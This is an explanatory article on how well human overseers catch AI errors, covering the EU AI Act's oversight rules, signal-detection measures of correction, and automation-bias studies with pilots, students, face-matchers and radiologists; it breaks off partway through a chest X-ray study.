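# When People Correct AI Errors and When They Accept Them

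## What counts as correcting a machine, and how it is measured

Human oversight of AI means having a person watch what an AI system produces and step in when it goes wrong. For example, a radiologist might read a scan after software has marked it, or a programmer might review code that a language model wrote. Psychologists and engineers studied this arrangement long before current AI, first with pilots and plant operators who supervised automatic controls. They mainly ask how often people correct the machine when it is wrong, and how often they spoil a result that was already right. Here, a human-AI team is one or more people and an AI system working on the same task, with a person able to change the result. The overseer is the person whose job includes catching and correcting the machine's errors.

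Lawmakers have assumed that overseers can do this job. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as consolidated on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Those people must be able to detect anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system, and override its output or stop it. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. These requirements are not yet binding. Under the amending regulation of 2026, published on EUR-Lex, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product legislation in Annex I. Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design later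 changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

AI developers make the same assumption. *Overreliance on AI*, a Microsoft review of about 60 papers by Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022), observes that calls for more human oversight make users "the last line of defense against AI failures". The review examines how those users tend to accept incorrect outputs.

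Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors an overseer has to catch. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe the resulting choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which are expensive to run in every setting where people oversee AI. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists. To find out whether overseers press it at the right moment, testers have to decide what to count, then run the system with known errors and count it.

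### Noticing, judging and repairing

Correcting an error takes three steps. The overseer notices that something may be wrong, judges that it is, and repairs it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a hospital tool that highlights suspect regions on head scans and gives a probability of bleeding. Suppose the tool misses a bleed. A radiologist who looks only at highlighted regions will not notice it. A second radiologist sees a faint shadow but decides the scanner caused it, which is a failure of judgement. A third is sure of the bleed but does not correct the report, because the hospital has given her no authority to change it or because forty more scans are waiting.

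In all three cases the wrong report goes out, but the remedies have little in common. Gaube and colleagues suggest clearer interfaces and alerts to help overseers notice problems, and explicit standards for what counts as a problem and feedback on past cases to help them judge. For the last step, intervening, they build on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) and ask whether the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and whether doing so is feasible given its cost and the time left.

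Judging is often the hardest of these. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, point out that users frequently cannot verify an output independently, because they depend on the system for what they would need to know. They propose giving users "defeaters", or information that the system is unreliable in the case at hand. An example would be a note that the patient is far older than anyone in the training data.

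Most experiments record only the person's final action, so readers cannot tell from a low score which step failed. Correction rates from yes-or-no tasks also tend to overstate how well people correct machines. If the only possible answers are "normal" and "abnormal", rejecting the wrong one automatically gives the right one, whereas a reviewer who deletes a false sentence from a machine's summary can replace it with another false sentence.

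### Four outcomes

Once the overseer has acted, every output falls into one of four cells.

| | Overseer accepts the output | Overseer rejects or changes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is wrong** | Undercorrection (a miss) | Correction (a hit) |
| **Output is right** | Correct acceptance | Overcorrection (a false alarm) |

The correction rate is the share of the machine's wrong outputs that the overseer rejects or repairs. Undercorrection means accepting a wrong output, and its rate is one minus the correction rate. Overcorrection means rejecting or changing a right output, and its rate is the share of right outputs that the overseer rejects or changes. A high correction rate alone is weak evidence of good oversight, since an overseer who rejects everything scores 100%.

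Each rate is calculated within one row of the table, so neither depends arithmetically on the base rate of errors, which is the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong. Researchers can therefore use the rates to compare overseers who worked with different machines, but they cannot tell from the rates alone whether an overseer improves the final result.

Research on automation also divides undercorrection by what the machine did. An error of commission is acting on wrong machine advice, such as treating a patient for a disease the software wrongly reported. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Both belong in the top left cell if the machine's silence counts as an output.

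This scheme is harder to apply to language models because their outputs can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*. A ten-sentence summary with one false sentence can be counted as one wrong output, or as nine right outputs and one wrong one. Researchers have to choose a unit, and a correction rate per sentence is not comparable with a correction rate per document.

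### Trust, reliance and two kinds of neglect

The table does not cover how the overseer feels about the machine. Trust is an attitude, while reliance means following the system's output, whatever one's attitude to it. *Trust in Automation* (2004), by the engineering psychologists John Lee and Katrina See, gives the standard account of trust, defining it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also rely on a system to save time and reduce their workload, among other reasons. A clerk with a long queue may follow software that she distrusts, and a pilot who trusts the autopilot may still check it because the procedure requires it.

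Lee and See also built on the idea of trust calibration, which they credit to Bonnie Muir's 1987 work on trust between humans and machines, among others. Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and how well the system performs. Too much trust can lead people to undercorrect, and too little can lead them to overcorrect. Some people reject good machine advice after seeing the machine err, a pattern known as algorithm aversion. But good calibration on average is not enough for finding errors. A reviewer who knows that a system is right 95% of the time, and trusts it to exactly that degree on every case, is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which outputs are wrong. Lee and See used a separate term, resolution, for how finely a person's trust varies with differences in what the system can do.

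Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its chance of failure warrants. A complacent overseer does not look at the evidence, while a biased one may see that it contradicts the machine and still side with the machine. Researchers cannot tell from an accepted error alone which of the two occurred, so they also have to record what people looked at or make sure that everyone has seen the evidence. Someone who seldom checks a system that almost never fails may be dividing her time sensibly, so a single missed error does not prove complacency.

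The simplest measure of reliance, and one researchers often use, is how frequently people's final answers agree with the AI's. As Ibrahim and colleagues explain, that count mixes people who followed the AI with people who would have given the same answer anyway. One alternative is the switch fraction, which measures how often people abandon their own first answer for the AI's. For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the AI's, divided by the distance between the two estimates. If someone first guesses 100, sees the AI's figure of 140 and settles on 110, the weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25.

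Both alternatives require people to give a first answer before they see the advice. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think before they can accept advice, so these better measurements may change the behaviour that researchers want to measure.

### Separating skill from readiness to object

Suppose a company warns its reviewers about AI errors and the reviewers' correction rate rises. They may have become better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or they may be objecting to more outputs, whether right or wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, approach this problem with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out a signal, in this case a wrong output, from background noise.

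In this theory, each output gives the overseer some impression of wrongness. The impression is stronger on average for wrong outputs, but some right outputs look more suspicious than some wrong ones. The overseer objects whenever the impression passes a threshold. In the basic version, the impressions from right and wrong outputs follow two normal curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out. The response criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves, and reflects how much evidence of error the overseer needs before objecting.

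Both come straight from the two rates:

d′ = z(correction rate) − z(overcorrection rate)

c = −½ × [z(correction rate) + z(overcorrection rate)]

The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A share of 50% gives 0, a share of 84% gives about 1, and a share of 10% gives about −1.28. An overseer who corrects wrong and right outputs equally often has a d′ of zero, however many objections she raises. A positive c means she wants strong evidence before she objects, and a negative c means she objects readily.

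Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used the same convention in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study where the overseers were themselves language models, and they give the main reason for reporting two numbers. Accuracy can change because an overseer distinguishes errors from correct work better (a higher d′) or because it has grown more suspicious (a lower c), and a single accuracy score cannot separate the two. A course that teaches reviewers what an invented citation looks like should raise d′. A memo urging vigilance might only lower c, so that reviewers catch more errors but also spoil more good work. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* applied the method to human overseers in two online experiments, where people had to confirm or reject information that an AI had extracted.

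These measures need a fair number of errors to be reliable. A reviewer who catches five errors out of five has a correction rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by adding half a case to the catches and one case to the total, which gives 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. This makes the formula usable, but the estimate still rests on only five cases. Even with 50 errors, an observed correction rate of 60% has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points either way.

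### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, so its accuracy is 95%. In this example, a reviewer's objection always corrects a wrong output and always makes a right output wrong.

The first reviewer corrects 60% of the errors and overcorrects 10% of the right outputs. The reviewer therefore fixes 30 of the 50 errors but spoils 95 of the 950 right outputs, and accuracy falls from 95% to 88.5%. Only 30 of the 125 objections, or 24%, are justified. In signal detection terms, d′ is about 1.53 and c is about 0.51.

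If a second reviewer has the same d′ but is more reluctant to object, so that overcorrection falls to 1%, the correction rate drops to about 21%. This reviewer fixes about 11 errors and spoils about 10 right outputs, leaving accuracy near 95.1%. Although nearly four in five errors get through, accuracy is still more than six percentage points higher than with the first reviewer.

The general condition takes one line of algebra. Let p be the base rate of errors. Out of all outputs, the overseer fixes a share equal to p times the correction rate and spoils a share equal to (1 − p) times the overcorrection rate. Accuracy rises only if the first share is larger than the second, which means

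correction rate ÷ overcorrection rate > (1 − p) ÷ p

When 5% of outputs are wrong, the right-hand side is 0.95/0.05, or 19. The first reviewer's ratio is 6, which is far too low. The second reviewer's is a little over 21, which is just high enough.

At this level of skill, the threshold that maximizes accuracy is a c of about 1.92. The reviewer then objects to only 0.4% of correct outputs and catches about one error in eight.

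| Reviewer (d′ about 1.53 throughout) | c | Errors fixed, of 50 | Right outputs spoiled, of 950 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects fairly readily | 0.51 | 30 | 95 | 88.5% |
| Reluctant to object | 1.56 | about 11 | about 10 | 95.1% |
| Best threshold for accuracy | 1.92 | about 6 | about 3 | 95.3% |

So whatever threshold this reviewer uses, they can add at most about 0.3 percentage points to accuracy. Catching 90% of the errors without lowering accuracy would take a d′ of about 2.95, almost double this reviewer's. When the machine is usually right, urging people to be more critical can easily make the result worse, and a large gain requires them to get better at telling errors from correct outputs.

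Whether a reviewer improves a machine's output depends heavily on how often the machine errs. The first reviewer would improve the output of any machine that errs more than one time in seven, because at that point the bar drops to 6. Researchers often plant far more errors than a good system makes, so that they have enough to count. A reviewer who helps in such an experiment can therefore do harm in the office, even with the same two rates. The rates may well change too, because it is harder to stay alert for rare errors.

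*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best criterion depends on the base rate, on d′ and on the value of each outcome. If a missed error does k times as much damage as a spoiled output, the bar of 19 falls to 19/k, and the first reviewer becomes worth having once k exceeds about 3.2, as it surely does for bleeding in the brain. The assumption that every false alarm spoils a right output is also too harsh on reviewers, because in many workplaces an objection only triggers a second look, which takes time but leaves the output intact. The assumption that every repair succeeds is too generous to them.

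### Two standards of success

The example compared the team with the machine working alone, but the team could equally be compared with the person working alone. According to Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, oversight may count as successful if the team does better than the AI, or if it does no worse than the unaided human.

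The two standards gave different results in Schlicker and colleagues' own experiment. Forty-eight physicians, some still in training, classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose accuracy fell over four blocks from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last three blocks, the physicians with AI did better than the AI alone but worse than physicians without it, so their oversight met the first standard but not the second. The first standard can be easy to meet, since in the final block the team's 58% accuracy only had to beat an AI that was wrong every time.

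The standards can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose the first reviewer in the worked example would get 80% of the cases right without AI. With AI, the reviewer and the machine together get 88.5% right. This meets the second standard, because the reviewer does better than before, but the machine alone would have gotten 95% right.

In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2024) treat doing better than the unaided human as the minimum to expect of a human-AI team. They note that many studies meet this standard because the AI was more accurate than the people, who could have improved simply by always following it. Such results don't show why a person should be involved, apart from legal and ethical reasons. The more demanding goal is complementarity, where the team does better than either the human or the AI alone. This is sometimes out of reach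 whatever the overseer does. If one partner is much more accurate than the other and both tend to fail on the same cases, the weaker one has little to add.

Regulators and oversight researchers tend to talk about harm more than accuracy. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), calls oversight effective when human involvement has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Gaube and colleagues judge it by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe, and they distinguish three levels of ambition: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so that the team may outperform either the person or the system alone. By any of these standards, a reviewer who lowers accuracy could still be doing her job, provided the errors she catches are the dangerous ones.

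The right comparison depends on the decision being made. A hospital deciding whether to have a physician check the AI it already uses needs to know whether the two together do better than the AI alone, and the AI's own answers are enough of a baseline for that. If the hospital is instead deciding whether to buy an AI for its physicians, it needs to know whether they do better with the AI than without it, which requires data from people who did the same task without any advice.

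## Pilots and system monitors: rare failures and divided attention

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. That mostly means watching for rare events, which people do badly. Citing Mackworth's 1950 vigilance research, Bainbridge noted that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little changes on it. She concluded that automatic alarms have to do the continuous monitoring. Someone still has to notice when an alarm fails.

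Bainbridge also found it ironic that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If it isn't, the operator has to take over before having time to work out what state the process is in. Bainbridge therefore thought that such an operator needs more skill than usual, despite getting less practice.

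### Three tasks at once

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Their 40 participants each completed four 30-minute sessions on a PC flight simulator. They steered by hand, managed the fuel, and oversaw an automatic routine for detecting system malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunctions it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected was constant for some participants, either high or low, and for others it alternated between the two every ten minutes.

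After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine performed at a constant level caught substantially fewer of its failures than participants whose routine alternated between better and worse performance. Some of the constant routines performed poorly throughout, so good performance can't be the whole explanation. Predictable behaviour may be enough to make people stop looking for failures.

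When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. This qualifies Bainbridge's argument, because people can oversee an automated system for half an hour if nothing else needs their attention. It may also explain why Thackray and Touchstone found no complacency when they compared monitoring with and without a computer's help in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (1989).

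A real system may go months without a failure, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) staged only one in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*. One group did all three flight tasks, a second only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. The group with three tasks was worse at spotting the automation's failure than people were at spotting engine malfunctions under manual control, so a heavy workload alone doesn't explain the misses. People seem to pay less attention to a task once a machine has taken it over.

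Molloy and Parasuraman also compared how many people caught a failure in the first and last ten minutes of the 30-minute session. More people caught it in the first ten minutes, both in the group with three tasks and in the group with the simple vigilance task. The people who only monitored the engines did equally well in both periods. In this experiment, people's attention faded when the display was very simple or when they had other tasks to do, but not when they only had to watch a moderately complex display.

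A single failure is more realistic, but it gives only one result per person, caught or missed, and makes it hard to separate several possible causes. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) examined those causes in two studies in which participants flew by hand while monitoring several aircraft displays. The researchers assessed the effects of system reliability, monitoring complexity, operator trust, and experience with the system. They also tested whether people could detect a single automation failure over three sessions.

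### Missed events and wrong directives

In the engine-monitoring experiments, the machine failed by staying silent. Automated aids can also give wrong instructions. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without such an aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do.

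Each student faced 100 events. Skitka set the aid to miss six of them and recommend the wrong action on another six, creating opportunities for errors of omission and commission, respectively. She told the students with the aid that it could fail in both ways but that their gauges and map were always accurate, so they could have resolved any doubt by glancing at the instruments.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (65%). Only one of them followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

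Students with the aid did better overall on the 100 events, according to the averages in Skitka's report. Students without the aid outperformed those who had it, according to the abstract of the published paper, but that holds only for the events on which the aid failed.

| Events handled correctly, on average | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid was right (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
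| Aid said nothing (6 events) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong directive (6 events) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The scoring in the two rows of six events is somewhat lenient. For an unannounced event, Skitka counted any response, even a wrong one, as noticing it. Students without an aid could not follow a wrong directive, and the totals imply that they received full marks for those six events.

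By the previous section's measures, the students corrected about 47% of the aid's errors and got wrong about 6% of what it got right. Someone who always followed the aid would have handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. The students with the aid averaged 88.7, which was five more than the students without it but barely more than they would have scored by always following it. An airline that cares about total performance should install this aid, but the same results are a reason not to install it if the 12 events on which it fails are the ones that cause crashes.

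High trust doesn't explain these errors well, because the students relied heavily on the aid while underestimating its performance. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, and they also underestimated how often its directives were right.

Skitka then tried several remedies on another 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. Having a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error. Neither did telling students that they must verify every directive, or showing the word "Verify" on the screen next to each one. Students who were taught about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they missed just as many unannounced events as the others.

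One possible reason is that a wrong directive at least gives a trained person something to check. When the aid says nothing, she has to remember to look without any cue. The result for pairs has limited implications because both members watched the same screen, and the co-pilot also worked through multiplication problems. The EU's rule for biometric identification, by contrast, requires two people to confirm a match separately.

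### Making people answer for the result

In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer such errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

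The benefit of accountability was less clear among professionals. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which electronic displays replace most of the dials. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it, and they made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and it doesn't establish that feeling accountable caused the checking, because careful pilots may be more likely to do both.

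*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 96 licensed physicians diagnosed ten written cases. The physicians gave their own diagnosis first, then saw one from GPT-5.2 with its reasons, and could revise their answer if the two differed. Liu and Wu told one group that the physician bore full responsibility and another that physicians and AI developers shared it equally. A third, "dynamic" group saw reminders of responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed. A control group received no statement about responsibility.

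Full responsibility produced almost the same accuracy as no statement, 59.6% against 59.2%. With only 24 physicians in each group, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 10. Equal responsibility lowered accuracy to 49.6%, although this difference could be due to chance. Equal responsibility also clearly widened the gap between physicians' confidence and their accuracy. The dynamic arrangement raised accuracy to 71.7% and narrowed that gap.

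The three experiments give little support to the idea that telling professionals they are responsible makes them more careful. Pilots and physicians probably already believe they are responsible, but students in a simulator may not, so the message could change students' behaviour more. A reminder at the moment of disagreement instead directs attention to a particular case that deserves another look.

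It's less clear that the reminder helped physicians catch the AI's errors, because Liu and Wu did not report how often physicians rejected wrong advice. Physicians in the dynamic group agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than the control group did, so part of their gain may have come from accepting good advice. The reminder also can't help when the physician and the AI make the same mistake, because nothing triggers it. Liu and Wu warn that its effect could fade as people get used to it.

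### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, proposed that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. On this account, a person with several tasks gives less attention to the automated one because neglecting the manual ones has visible bad effects. She then misses problems that the automation fails to report. If it gives a wrong directive, she may follow it without looking at the instruments, or look at them without taking in what they show.

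The glass-cockpit pilots provide some evidence for this last possibility. Mosier and colleagues found that when the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" cues that would have confirmed the automation's message but had not been there. Overseers who are asked whether they checked may therefore give a wrong answer that they sincerely believe.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed evidence that experts are susceptible to both problems, that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. Skitka's results mostly fit this, although training her students about the two kinds of error did help. It reduced the number of wrong directives they followed by about a third, but they still followed more than two in five.

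If attention is the problem, however, the overseer may not be at fault. Someone with three tasks must neglect each of them some of the time. The psychologist Neville Moray objected that researchers can't call a person complacent until they have worked out how often an ideal monitor would check and shown that the person checks less often. Even an ideal monitor will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs.

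A simple version of this calculation shows what is involved. Let p be the chance that an output contains an error the machine has not flagged, s the chance that a check would find it, L the loss that finding it would prevent, and k the cost of the check, including whatever the person neglects meanwhile. Checking is worthwhile if

p × s × L > k

Suppose that checking a document takes one minute and always reveals an error, that one document in 500 is wrong, and that a missed error causes five hours of extra work. Each check then saves 0.6 minutes on average, less than the minute it takes, so a sensible reviewer would skip it and accept the occasional error. If a missed error instead causes 50 hours of extra work, each check saves six minutes on average, and she should check every document.

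By this standard, the 1993 result is ambiguous. People have good reason to check a machine more often if its reliability keeps changing, so part of the difference between the two groups may have been sensible. People whose routine was constantly poor had less excuse for checking it rarely. Skitka's students are harder to defend, because the aid was wrong on 12 of 100 events and accurate gauges were on the same screen. If they had paid less attention to the gauges in order to steer better, they should have steered better than the students without an aid, but they didn't. Still, Skitka didn't specify how much weight steering errors carried, so we can't calculate exactly how often her students should have checked the gauges.

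The ideal rate of checking also depends on whose losses count. A student who earns the same course credit regardless of the outcome has little reason to check. An airline would want more checking in the same cockpit because it has more to lose from a missed failure.

### Rare errors and the bar for objecting

Looking at every output does not solve the problem, because rarity also affects how people judge what they see. In visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Much of it may come from a shift in the response criterion. People who learn that "nothing wrong" is nearly always the right answer will want stronger evidence before saying that something is wrong.

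Signal detection theory shows how large this shift can be without any loss of skill. For an overseer who wants to be right as often as possible, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

where ln is the natural logarithm and p is now the base rate of errors. The reviewer in the earlier worked example, with a d′ of 1.53, caught only about one error in eight at her best criterion for a base rate of 5%. At a base rate of 10%, her best criterion is 1.44 and she catches 25% of the errors. If half the outputs are wrong, it is 0 and she catches 78%.

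Real people may shift less than this, but the direction of the shift matters for anyone who tests overseers. In an experiment where half of the outputs are wrong, a person's correction rate could be six times as high as it would be at work, even if she is equally skilled and attentive in both places. The shift is dangerous when missed errors do much more damage than false alarms.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, looked for this effect in people advised by an AI. Participants saw two photographs and decided whether they showed the same person, as a border guard does with a passport. The advice came from a real face-recognition program that was right about 93% of the time. In one experiment, 78 people worked through three blocks of 40 pairs in which 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs were mismatches. Nobody told them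 these percentages.

When mismatches were rare, participants developed a considerable bias towards answering "match", but their overall accuracy did not change significantly. This can happen because leaning towards the common answer produces more correct answers on the many matches, which offset the extra errors on the few mismatches. Stable overall accuracy offers little reassurance for border control, where the mismatches are impostors.

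The evidence is mixed on whether people detect a smaller share of mismatches when mismatches are rare. Kokje and colleagues found that participants did worse on mismatches than on matches at every frequency, with no significant change as mismatches became rarer. Two earlier studies without AI also found no significant effect of rarity, while a third, by Papesh and Goldinger, found that people were much worse at detecting mismatches when they were rare. Papesh and Goldinger told participants after each decision whether it was right, which may have taught them how rare mismatches were.

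Kokje and colleagues could easily have missed such a drop. Their block with 5% mismatches contained only two, one of which came with wrong advice. They also used different pairs of faces in each block, so the difficulty of a few photographs could have hidden or imitated an effect. They varied how rare the mismatches were and kept the AI's errors at three per block, so their result shows the effect of rare mismatches on people's judgement, but not what happens as the AI becomes more reliable.

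In a face-matching experiment by Fysh and Bindemann that Kokje and colleagues describe, participants completed a round in which the AI was always right, and they received feedback on their own performance. Afterwards they relied on the AI more and made more errors when it began to give wrong advice.

Kokje and colleagues tested whether people rely on an AI more sensibly when they are told how accurate it is. The 94 students in the study saw advice from the same program under three labels: 95% accurate, 70% accurate or accuracy unknown. A fourth set of pairs came with no advice. Average performance was highest with the "unknown" label, but it did not differ significantly among the three labels. Under every label, students did worse when the advice was wrong than they did on average with no advice.

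The 70% label was false, so this experiment tests the effect of beliefs about accuracy more than the effect of honest disclosure. But Kokje and colleagues cite an earlier study by Carragher and Hancock in which the stated accuracy figures were true, and participants who knew them performed about as well as those who did not. Like the perfectly calibrated reviewer described earlier, those who knew the figures still did not know which answers were wrong.

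The program did have some information of that kind. It measured how similar two faces were and answered "match" above a fixed cut-off, and most of its wrong answers were close to that cut-off. In a third experiment, Kokje and colleagues showed 75 people the similarity score alongside the program's answer for half the pairs. The scores made people more certain. They also raised accuracy by about one percentage point, but only because people accepted more of the program's right answers, while catching no more of its wrong ones.

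## Radiologists: experience and the weighing of AI advice

Skitka's students had little practice at the tasks they shared with a machine. Radiologists train for years to read scans unaided, so they should be better able to notice when software has misread one. Several research teams have tested how well this training protects them from accepting the software's errors, and whether they give AI advice the weight it deserves.

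### Twelve wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what was presented as an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The system was simulated, so the researchers could decide when it would be wrong. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

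According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the 11 least experienced radiologists had been reading mammograms for five months on average. The 11 in the middle had 13 months' experience, and the five most experienced had almost 11 years.

| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
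|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists chose the correct category more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they were still wrong more than half the time. If these averages apply to the 40 test mammograms, the least experienced got about 62% of them right overall and the most experienced about 71%, compared with 70% for anyone who always followed the system.

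The least experienced radiologists rejected correct AI suggestions (20.3%) about as often as they corrected wrong ones (19.8%), so their changes did not improve the results. The most experienced rejected 17.7% of correct suggestions and corrected 45.5% of wrong ones. BI-RADS has several categories, so a radiologist could also reject a wrong suggestion and choose another wrong category. The correction rates don't include these cases.

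The least experienced group gave the system's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a 2. Given those beliefs, they had good reason to defer to the system. The rating of 9 was also reasonable after ten correct suggestions in a row.

Simulating the AI let the researchers show every radiologist the same 12 errors. With a real system that erred on one case in 50, each radiologist would have had to read about 600 mammograms to encounter that many. But a simulation can't show how often radiologists accept a real system's errors. Those errors may occur in difficult cases where the radiologist is also unsure, or they may be blunders that no professional would accept. After a few weeks of use, radiologists might also learn to distrust a system with a 30% error rate.

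The researchers acknowledged a more basic limitation, that they had no readings made without the system for comparison. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been so difficult that the radiologists would have misread them anyway. If so, the fall from 82.3% to 45.5% overstates the system's influence, and part of the gap between the groups reflects differences in ordinary skill at reading mammograms.

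*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes the missing comparison with unaided reading. Nine readers assessed scans of brain blood vessels from 20 cases, both with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable without AI but only 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. This is better evidence that experience protects people from false alarms, although each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

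An AI can also mislead radiologists by failing to flag a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which the median share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed them. The radiologists also spent less time looking, which fits the idea that automation bias comes partly from reduced attention.

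A radiologist who resists the AI's advice when choosing a BI-RADS category may still follow it when deciding how to manage the patient. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, the AI sometimes gave wrong estimates. When trainees chose the correct category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to match the estimate 19.4% of the time. Researchers who record only the category would miss these changes.

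The experiments above concentrate on cases where the AI is wrong, so they don't imply that AI makes breast screening worse overall. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the MASAI trial in Sweden, which counted every case. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do.

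### Too little weight on average

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients, and used a real AI that gave a probability for each abnormality. They varied whether the radiologists saw these probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. Sixty-eight radiologists assessed the same patients both with and without the AI, so the researchers could measure how much it changed each one's assessments.

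Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists. They got similar results when they defined the correct answer in other ways.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions brought their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI lacked, did make them more accurate. Someone who combined the two sources as well as possible would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

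The AI did not change radiologists' accuracy on average, because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and worse when it gave a mid-range probability. Extra information can't make people less accurate on average if they use it correctly, so the radiologists must have been using the AI's predictions incorrectly.

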